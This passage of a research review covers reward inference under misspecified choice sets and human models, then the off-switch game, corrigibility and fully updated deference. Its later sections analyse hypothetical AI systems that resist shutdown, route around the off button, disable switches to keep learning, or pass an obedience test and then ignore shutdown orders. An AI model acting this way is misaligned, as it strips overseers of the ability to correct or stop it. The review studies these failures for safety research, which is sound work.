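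This can also cause a false alarm in the three-path example. Suppose the person did want to avoid the laptop, which is a goal in the hypothesis space, but never noticed path B, so C was the best option they knew of. The robot's choice set is then wrong because it includes B. If the robot considers only A and C, the probability of β = 0 falls from 89% to 52%, and the probability of goal 2 rises from 55% to 74%.

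Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the person had access to the best option in either set, and the number shows how the robot's assumed set of options differs from the real one. They leave out cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot would notice at once and could switch to a safe policy.

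To compare the classes, they simulated people choosing routes through four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. The robot had to infer how much the person minded lava and each extra step. Its hypothesis space included the true reward function, so the differences came from the choice set alone. They ran 24 trials per class and measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set.

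| Class | Did the person have the best option? | Robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Omits some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Omits some and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors made no difference to how well the robot performed. B3 had by far the worst errors, with a maximum regret of 24.7 against 1.6 for B2. In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. For example, someone whose only routes are long and cross a lot of lava picks the least bad one. The robot leaves out the even worse route they rejected and assumes that shorter routes with less lava were available. It concludes that the person likes lava and long walks,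 when they actually dislike both. This mistake is much less likely in B2, where the robot's set includes everything the person turned down.

Swapping the robot's set with the person's turns A1 into A2, and vice versa, and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if each case is as likely as its swapped version and the person would make the same choice from either set.

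They suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This doesn't always help. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The robot's set included all of those routes and one more that avoided the lava, and the regret was still 0.666. The other choice sets were random, so the averages don't show how often real people's blind spots would cause each kind of error.

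### Features from networks and language models

A neural network can learn a reward directly from raw observations, so nobody has to list the features. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, argue that such rewards tend to be brittle, because a few demonstrations cannot show which details of a scene mattered. Their alternative, ALGAE, asks a language model to propose missing features:

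1. The robot learns weights for its current features and computes the best path under them.
2. The language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, compares that path with the person's demonstration and names a feature that might explain the difference.
3. The model writes code to calculate the feature, and the robot adds it to the list and learns new weights.
4. The process repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

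ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00, where 1 is the best possible result, in three simulated grid tasks with new goal locations, and 0.90 when a robot arm had to avoid a laptop. But in simulation, step 4 measured closeness using the *true* features, which a robot in someone's home would not have. Peng and colleagues say that, ideally, a person would judge whether the robot is doing what that person wants.

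In newer systems, language models supply more of the hypothesis space. In *GRACE* (2025), a model writes entire reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them using expert demonstrations. The recovered rewards sometimes failed to train the correct behaviour, so a later stage prompts the model to add intermediate rewards that make learning easier. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a model to generate hypotheses about someone's preferences, then updates on their actions. *AutoToM* (2025) does something similar for beliefs and other mental states, and discards unlikely hypotheses before the final calculation. Unlike a fixed list of features, these spaces can change with the situation. But the posterior covers only the hypotheses that the model proposed and the system kept, so realizability now depends on the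 model proposing the right one.

Recent robotics work still assumes a list of candidate features. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, note that engineers, networks or language models could supply the features, and then take the set as given. They study listed features that the person neglected while demonstrating. If someone paid no attention to a laptop, for example, every possible weight on distance from the laptop fits the demonstrations equally well, so the weight is non-identifiable. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

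In a study of 12 people, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalized scale, while asking for new demonstrations without guidance reduced it by 0.018. Much of the gain came from giving the new demonstrations more weight on the named feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

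Before any of this, a language model removes features it judges irrelevant. The prompt used with GPT-5.2 includes an instruction to reject a feature if its importance is unclear. This saves the person from pointless questions, but a system meant to prevent harm would probably need to keep such features by default.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with questions that ask the person to choose between two paths. The prior keeps what the robot learned about well-demonstrated features, makes no assumption about neglected ones, and puts the weights of apparently irrelevant ones near zero. In simulation, this improved the result by an average of 13% over the standard method after five questions. Strong enough evidence can still change a near-zero weight. But when the robot tells the person to focus on the neglected features, its likelihood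 leaves out all the others, so the answers cannot correct the weight of a feature that the language model wrongly judged irrelevant.

A more cautious approach keeps every reward function that fits the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these functions the feasible set and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over it. This limits the damage from non-identifiability, but the worst-case guarantee requires the true reward function to be in the feasible set, which depends on interpreting the feedback correctly. If the method treats a demonstration as optimal when the person made a mistake, it may rule out the reward function that describes what they want.

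## Assumptions about how people choose

A reward function predicts behaviour only when combined with a behaviour model, so each hypothesis about a person includes both. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the behaviour model a *planner*. The planner takes a reward function and returns a *policy*, which specifies what the person would do in every situation.

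Researchers usually choose the planner in advance. They spread their prior over many reward functions but put all of it on one behaviour model, normally one of three:

- **Optimality:** the person always takes an action that leads to the highest total reward.
- **Boltzmann rationality:** the person takes better actions more often, and β sets how reliably.
- **Causal entropy maximisation:** the person seeks total reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, both now and later.

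A robot that learns β, like the one Bobu and colleagues built, still considers only one formula for how people choose. No value of β describes a person who is consistently short-sighted or misinformed.

### Opposite goals that produce the same behaviour

Suppose a robot has watched its owner long enough to know the owner's complete policy, which is to slow the robot down whenever the baby is asleep and otherwise leave it alone. Armstrong and Mindermann assume this much knowledge from the start, so further observation cannot help. At least three pairs of a reward function and a planner (the process that turns rewards into choices) fit this policy perfectly.

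| How the owner chooses | What the owner wants | What a robot serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | Quiet while the baby sleeps | Keep quiet |
| Always takes the worst action | Noise while the baby sleeps | Make noise |
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | Nothing | Anything |

A person who wants noise and always does the worst thing for that goal behaves the same as one who wants quiet and always does the best thing for it. A planner, meaning a rule that maps reward functions to policies, can also ignore the reward function and return the same policy every time, which makes that policy compatible with every goal. For any goal and any behaviour, there is some planner that connects the two, so knowing a person's whole policy doesn't rule out any goal.

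In Bayesian terms, the probability of the policy given a reward function R is an average over planners:

P(policy | R) = sum over planners p of P(policy | R, p) × P(p)

This number is undefined without a prior on planners. If the rational and anti-rational pairs each get half the weight, the average reward function is zero everywhere. A robot that maximises average reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method, would then rank quiet and noise equally.

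Watching a person in many different environments can resolve some ambiguities about rewards, but not this one, because the anti-rational owner behaves the same as the rational one in all of them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the result, contrasts this with physics. If two theories of gravity always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. But if two accounts of a person's preferences make the same predictions, a robot trying to help might do opposite things depending on which one it uses.

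### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Favouring simple hypotheses is the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem, and it works for predicting what comes next. Here the robot can already predict everything the owner will do, and only the explanation is in doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue as follows:

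1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Starting from the policy, a little extra code gives a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero. It is just as easy to build a "greedy" planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and pair it with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Reversing the signs gives an anti-rational version.
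3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits.
4. A pair that matches human judgement about what the person wants and where they go wrong is longer, because it has to describe their biases.

They prove the first three steps for programming languages in which the basic operations are short. They need this restriction because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written simply as "0". The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support with evidence. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full description of a person would have to include the exact size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so the policy alone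 doesn't determine which explanation is sensible.

A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. If the sensible pair were 50 bits longer than a degenerate one, it would start at odds of about one to a quadrillion, and no observation of behaviour would change those odds.

Even if the fourth step is wrong, simplicity cannot reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner takes only a few bits, so the original and reversed planner-reward pairs have almost the same length. Which is shorter may depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann find that measures that count a program's running time don't solve the problem either.

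### What could separate the pairs

People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones would be enough to infer the rest from data.

Assuming that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational rules out the explanation that the owner wants noise and always fails to get it. It does not rule out a greedy planner paired with a reward for whatever the person does. Under that explanation nobody makes mistakes, so someone who locks themselves out of their house wanted to be locked out. The designer therefore needs a further assumption about which rewards are plausible.

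Asking the owner doesn't avoid the problem, because answering is also an action the robot has to interpret. An anti-rational owner who wants noise would ask for quiet. The robot can trust the answer only if its designer has assumed that people usually tell the truth about what they want. This assumption is reasonable, but what people say about their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

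Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no labelled variables.

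### Ordinary mistakes that look like preferences

A model that treats people as roughly rational but leaves out something ordinary is a more realistic danger than a robot that assumes people are anti-rational, which nobody builds in practice. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give several examples in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

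They also simulated a person with nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, who leaves it until the last day. A rational person would do it on day one or not at all. One Bayesian learner assumed the person was rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that the person thought finishing wasn't worth the effort. When the person finally did the task, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to noise. Another learner, which also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give immediate drawbacks and rewards extra weight, never became confident that the person didn't care about finishing. Widening the set of behaviour models helped only because the researchers had thought of the right bias.

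Long-term plans are hard to infer from short records of behavior. Internet companies have brief records of many people, and even their longer records mostly cover what people do online. These records may show someone reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that the course led to.

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour can favour the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. Suppose this model gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day, leaving 1% for what the person actually does on day 100. Suppose a second model includes the real goal but is less precise about the details, and gives each day's actual behaviour, including day 100, a probability of 90%. The full record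 is then about 140 times more likely under the first model, which is wrong.

Biases do less damage if the learner knows about them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, since researchers have no way to check a real person's reward function. In a driving task with four possible reward functions, they varied how many steps ahead the driver planned and told the learner the number. They measured *log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the true reward function. Lower is better, and giving all four functions equal probability scores 1.386.

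| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability on the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The most far-sighted drivers revealed almost nothing about their goals, because they merged into traffic in much the same way whatever those goals were. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which showed what they wanted. In small random environments, with enough data, every bias tested except a distorted view of gains and losses had some setting that made inference more accurate than with a fully rational person.

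A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, however, could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a distant one. A Boltzmann learner takes this as evidence that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one, or better. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage, even if the learner was wrong about how strong the bias was. But learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model of the bias, which researchers rarely have for real people.

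### Which wrong models still give the right goal

These examples don't show how wrong a model can be before the inferred goal becomes unreliable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a learner with unlimited data. The person's real behaviour model, g, turns the true reward function R* into a policy. The learner assumes a different model, f, and settles on some reward function R′ that explains the same policy:

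f(R′) = g(R*)

The assumed model f is *robust* to this error if every such R′ is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Robustness also requires that f would have led to an equivalent reward function had it been correct, and that the person never does anything that is impossible under f.

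| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are always the most likely | Only a wrong β |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

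The Boltzmann model is the most robust to errors about how people choose. If people order their favourite drink most often, a Boltzmann learner will identify the favourite even if their other orders don't follow the formula. It may rank the other drinks wrongly, which matters if the favourite is unavailable. The guarantee of learning the whole ranking also fails if someone is more careful about some decisions than others, because the theorem requires the same β in all situations. If a habit or a false belief makes a worse action the most common one, even the guarantee of identifying the favourite fails.

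With any of the three models, a learner can infer the wrong rewards if it assumes the wrong *discount factor*, γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose someone can have a snack worth 1 point now or a prize worth 3 points in two steps. If their γ is 0.5, the prize is worth 0.75 points to them now, so they take the snack. A learner that assumes a γ of 0.9 would expect them to wait for any prize worth more than 1.23 points, so it concludes that the prize is worth less than that.

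The general proof uses changes to a reward function that should make no difference. One is *potential shaping*, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these changes are discounted and added up along a path, everything cancels except the number for the starting state. Every path from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the best choice stays the same. But the terms cancel only if the discount factor γ is correct, so a learner with the wrong γ will treat some reward functions as interchangeable even though their best actions differ. A similar argument applies to the *dynamics*, the probabilities that each action leads to each outcome.

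Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount factor γ surprising, because researchers often choose its value rather arbitrarily. Limiting the learner to rewards that are weighted sums of a few features generally doesn't change the results, although a very narrow space of rewards can. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, γ doesn't affect which policy is best.

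The 2023 paper treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish a small error from a disastrous one. It also leaves open what happens when γ is only slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions, and calls a model ε-robust if the learned reward function is always within ε of the true one. Its analysis suggests that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

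### Whether small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they begin with a worst case. They measure the error in the behaviour model by the KL divergence between a person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. The learner picks the reward parameters that make the data most likely. They prove that, for any set of recorded continuous actions, there is a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, yet whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

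They construct this person by raising only the probability of the recorded actions. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. If θ is almost zero, the person follows the standard model except in a tiny interval around the recorded action, where the probability density is a billion times higher. If that action is close to 1, the learner infers a high θ. The interval can be so narrow that the two models agree almost everywhere else.

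Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the dataset. They rule it out by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is *strongly concave* in the reward parameters. This means that it curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola whose curvature is a constant, c. They then prove:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

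The KL divergence here measures the error in the behaviour model, averaged over the situations the person visits. Halving it halves the bound. With a divergence of 0.05, the average squared error is at most 0.05 if c is 2, and at most 10 if c is 0.01. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails, but don't establish how often it holds.

They also derive linear bounds for people with a wrong discount factor or a mistaken picture of the dynamics, but these can be very loose. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the dynamics limits the KL divergence only to 10. A model with a divergence that large would typically give the person's actions less than 1/20,000 of their real probability.

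The experiments gave better results than these bounds guarantee. In three grid environments, simulated people overestimated their control over their movements or put too little weight on the future. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the behaviour model. Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play toward the imitation policy, the inferred reward steadily improved.

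However, the unknown reward in each experiment was a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. This leaves far fewer ways to go wrong than the large spaces that Skalse and Abate study. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one set of reward parameters fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. The two papers also differ on how to measure error. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes no decision, but the result is far from the original in squared distance. A tiny reward function and its negative are very close together, but they lead to opposite actions. A small squared error is therefore reassuring only if the true reward function is large by comparison.

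A newer result measures the loss from acting on the learned reward instead. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. Their main theorems assume that the expert fits the causal entropy model exactly. In an appendix, they allow the expert to act on a slightly different reward function from the true one. Up to constant factors, they prove:

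loss from the learned reward ≤ estimation error + the expert's own loss

The expert's loss is the largest shortfall in their behaviour across the available environments, measured by the true reward function. More demonstrations shrink the estimation error but never remove the expert's loss, so the learner does about as well as the person it learned from. If the only mistake is about how random the expert is, doubling that mistake quadruples the bound on the expert's loss.

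The proof requires the two reward functions to be extremely close. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, the weights can differ by only about five millionths, where the weight vector has a length of at most 1. Worst-case proofs often set much stricter limits than necessary, so the method may work with much larger errors in practice. The experiments don't test this, because their simulated experts fit the model exactly.

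The bound also requires one nearby reward function to explain the expert's behaviour in every available environment, and there may be no such function for a short-sighted person. A learner with the wrong discount factor concluded from the person's choice of the snack that the prize was worth less than 1.23 snacks. But the same person would choose a 50% chance of getting the prize immediately over the snack, which implies that the prize is worth more than two snacks.

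## Deference to humans when the true goal is missing

A robot that has inferred the wrong goal does less damage if people can switch it off. But a robot can rarely achieve a goal once it is off, so almost any fixed goal gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes removing that reason by making the robot uncertain about what people want. Someone reaching for the switch then gives the robot evidence that its plan is bad, so a robot whose goal is whatever the person wants has no reason to resist.

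### The off-switch game

The game has one robot and one person. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either approves it or switches the robot off. Being off is worth 0, and the action is worth U, which only the person knows. The robot's only aim is to maximize the value to the person.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids the 40% chance of a booking she would dislike, which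 would lose 20 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Now suppose Rob's designer assumed that nobody dislikes a nice hotel, and let Rob consider only values from 5 to 60. Rob is sure that Alice will approve, so booking and asking are both worth 32.5. If asking has any downside, such as taking a minute of Alice's time, Rob will book without asking. If the hotel is actually worth −20 to Alice, she loses 20, which Rob could have prevented by asking.

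Even if Rob does ask, it can't learn the truth from Alice's refusal. If Rob thinks Alice never makes mistakes, her "no" has probability zero under every hypothesis, so Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. If Rob thinks she sometimes makes mistakes, it has to treat this "no" as one of them.

Rob also has less reason to ask if Alice's answer might be unreliable. In Neth's example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, but he might mishear her or suspect that she isn't being honest with herself. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. The same calculation gives the thresholds for the other two ranges.

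| Values Rob considers | Book at once | Ask first, if answers are always right | Error rate above which Rob stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 5 to 60 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

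S is how steeply, on average, the person's chance of approving rises with the value of the action. C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and when the person has good judgement, but a confident robot with an erratic supervisor should go ahead. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

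A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. The theory therefore depends on the robot's uncertainty being about right, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume by drawing the true value from the robot's own prior. They leave misspecification to later work.

### What else deference requires

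The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, and his theorem seems to apply to asking Alice. Neth points out that the theorem applies only to someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule.

Designers might have good reasons to build a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. Under some decision rules of both kinds, a system will turn down free information. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic system will sometimes update incorrectly. If it knows this, it can have reason to avoid evidence that it might misuse.

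Even when Good's theorem holds, listening to someone is different from deferring to them. Suppose Rob considers values from −10 to 90 and thinks 2% of Alice's answers are wrong. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking immediately, because Rob would book whatever she said.

Neth concludes that the prior still matters. Writing down the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard as writing down the right reward function, and the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify the reward function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a version in which the robot learns from a person's stated preferences. They prove that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision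 only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. This is a necessary condition, so a robot that is uncertain about the wrong set of goals may still not defer.

### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming mistake can defeat the off switch. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows.)

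In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky plan is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers wrote a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error values the risky plan at 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1, so it always prefers the risky plan.

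The person can give orders, which the robot treats as evidence about θ. But convincing the faulty robot that θ is 1 only makes the risky plan more attractive to it. An order to shut down has no more effect, because the robot expects to gain by carrying on. These are the best results the person can hope for:

| θ | Robot's formula | Probability | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 45% | 2 |
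| 0 | Sign error | 5% | 2 |
| 1 | Correct | 45% | 1 |
| 1 | Sign error | 5% | −50 |

The last row contributes −2.5 to the expected value, and the total is −1.05. The person would be better off without the robot, whatever orders they give. The faulty robot has the correct prior on θ, but it interprets the person's orders using the wrong formula, so its posterior is wrong and does not converge to the true value. It also has no hypothesis under which the risky plan is worth −50.

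Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe plan every time and press the button if the robot starts on the risky one. This policy earns 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it isn't, so its expected value is 0.9.

The problem returns if the robot can reach the same outcome by a path on which the button doesn't work. The faulty robot assumes that people occasionally give a wrong order, so on the usual path it sees a small chance of being told to shut down by mistake. It takes the other path to avoid that chance, and the 5% chance of losing 50 is back. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive:

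- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does a robot with the correct formula, and the person gets nothing from either.
- **Compensation for shutting down.** The robot receives whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot something. It fails if avoiding it brings even a slight gain, for instance because the robot can reuse the button's hardware.

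Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that people can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it, even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic. He argues that a request to shut down is credible evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so many AI systems would want to comply. In his view, anyone who expects otherwise has to defend the assumption that the system will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. Carey's faulty robot is badly confused about human preferences because of a single sign error. Neither paper answers the empirical question of how often training produces errors that severe.

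### Obeying first and testing the model

A robot that always obeys would avoid the disaster in Carey's first example, but it could never correct a person's mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model of them does better than one that follows every order.

The engineer again supplies the features, and the robot estimates their weights from the person's orders. In simulations, robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the correct set, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than always-obedient robots. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

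They also propose a test for missing features, based on a method they call *policy mixing*:

1. The robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds, which was ten in their experiment.
2. For each of those orders, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether the order is the best action under the estimate.
3. If nearly all the orders pass, the robot starts to act on its own estimate of what the person wants. Otherwise it keeps obeying.

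The estimate in the second step is the set of weights that makes the order most probable, with a limit on how large the weights can be. With a high enough limit, an order fails the test only if no weights would make it the best action.

Suppose the household robot can take a route of 5, 7 or 9 metres, and path length is its only feature. Its owner orders the 7-metre route because it avoids the baby's room. A preference for short routes would favour 5 metres and a preference for long ones would favour 9, so no weight on path length makes 7 metres the best choice. The robot could infer from several orders like this that its features are inadequate.

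In the simulations, robots that used the test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But the test becomes less sensitive as the list of features grows, because a longer list can fit more orders by chance. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their method.

Carey agrees that policy mixing would stop a robot from carrying out a bad plan if the rest of its model worked. He then describes a robot whose model treats two different actions as one. The person always orders the better action, but the robot records both under the same label, so it appears to predict every order and passes the test. When it starts acting on its own, it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later instruction to do so. The gap is in the robot's *ontology*, the objects, variables and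 concepts it uses to model the world, so comparing orders with predictions cannot reveal it.

### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty shrinks as a system learns, and the incentive to defer shrinks with it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a capable AI would anticipate this and resist shutdown from the start. The argument runs as follows:

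1. The designers give the AI three candidate goals, U1, U2 and U3, each with a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best for all three.
2. The AI assumes that people's behaviour depends on which candidate is correct, and that people left to themselves would do fairly well by it.
3. The AI starts to pursue U1 and sees people approaching the shutdown button. It infers that U1 is wrong, which leaves U2 and U3 at 50% each.
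4. If its only other options are to pick one of these goals or to compromise between them, it may prefer to shut down and let people pursue the right one.
5. It also has the option of avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursuing that goal itself.
6. If it expects to do better this way than people would without it, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

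Suppose that achieving the correct goal scores 100, guessing or compromising scores 50 on average, and people left to themselves would score 60. Shutting down then beats guessing, 60 to 50. But if the AI can learn the correct goal using time and resources worth 10, it scores 90 by avoiding shutdown and learning first. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, but they had acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

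The danger arises if the people's true goal, V, is none of the three. The evidence may then lead the AI to U2, because U2 fits their behaviour best of the three. The AI expects to score 90 by U2, but the result could be terrible according to V. Arbital uses T for the goal the AI would arrive at after seeing all the evidence it can get. An AI that can predict where its learning will lead has much the same incentives as one given T as a fixed goal. It also has a reason to stop people from correcting its prior, since a new prior might lead it to a goal other than T.

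Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them shut it down, because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. It asks them what the colour is, and once they answer red, it no longer needs them.

One possible fix is to make the AI believe it can never find out which goal is correct. Arbital replies that this conflicts with the second premise. The AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour depends on the correct goal, so it can learn the goal by watching them. If some uncertainty cannot be resolved, the AI will average over the remaining candidates and treat the average as a fixed goal.

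Defenders of goal uncertainty can reasonably reply that the example goes wrong because V has a prior of zero. If V had been U2, the AI's plan would have given people 90 instead of the 60 they could achieve alone. Resisting shutdown would then have been right by people's own standards, and the AI would have stopped deferring only once deference had become harmful. On this view, fully updated deference is not a separate problem. Designers still have to write a prior that includes V and keep the AI's beliefs accurate, even if commercial pressure favours systems good at taking action over systems good at finding the truth.

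Sceptics can accept all of this and still reject the approach. Many want a working off switch because they expect the prior to be wrong, or because they doubt that any amount of behaviour can identify human values. Goal uncertainty can't be the safeguard they want, because it works only if value learning succeeds. It could still be useful for a time if AI systems remain far from having learned all they can, or if cognitive science improves fast enough to keep supplying good enough priors as the systems advance.

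Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued over the same point in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell held that a method for learning values is progress even if people can't state those values, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But he argued that an AI with a faulty rule would still resist shutdown, and that a perfect rule would make an off switch unnecessary.

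### Ranking deference above the task

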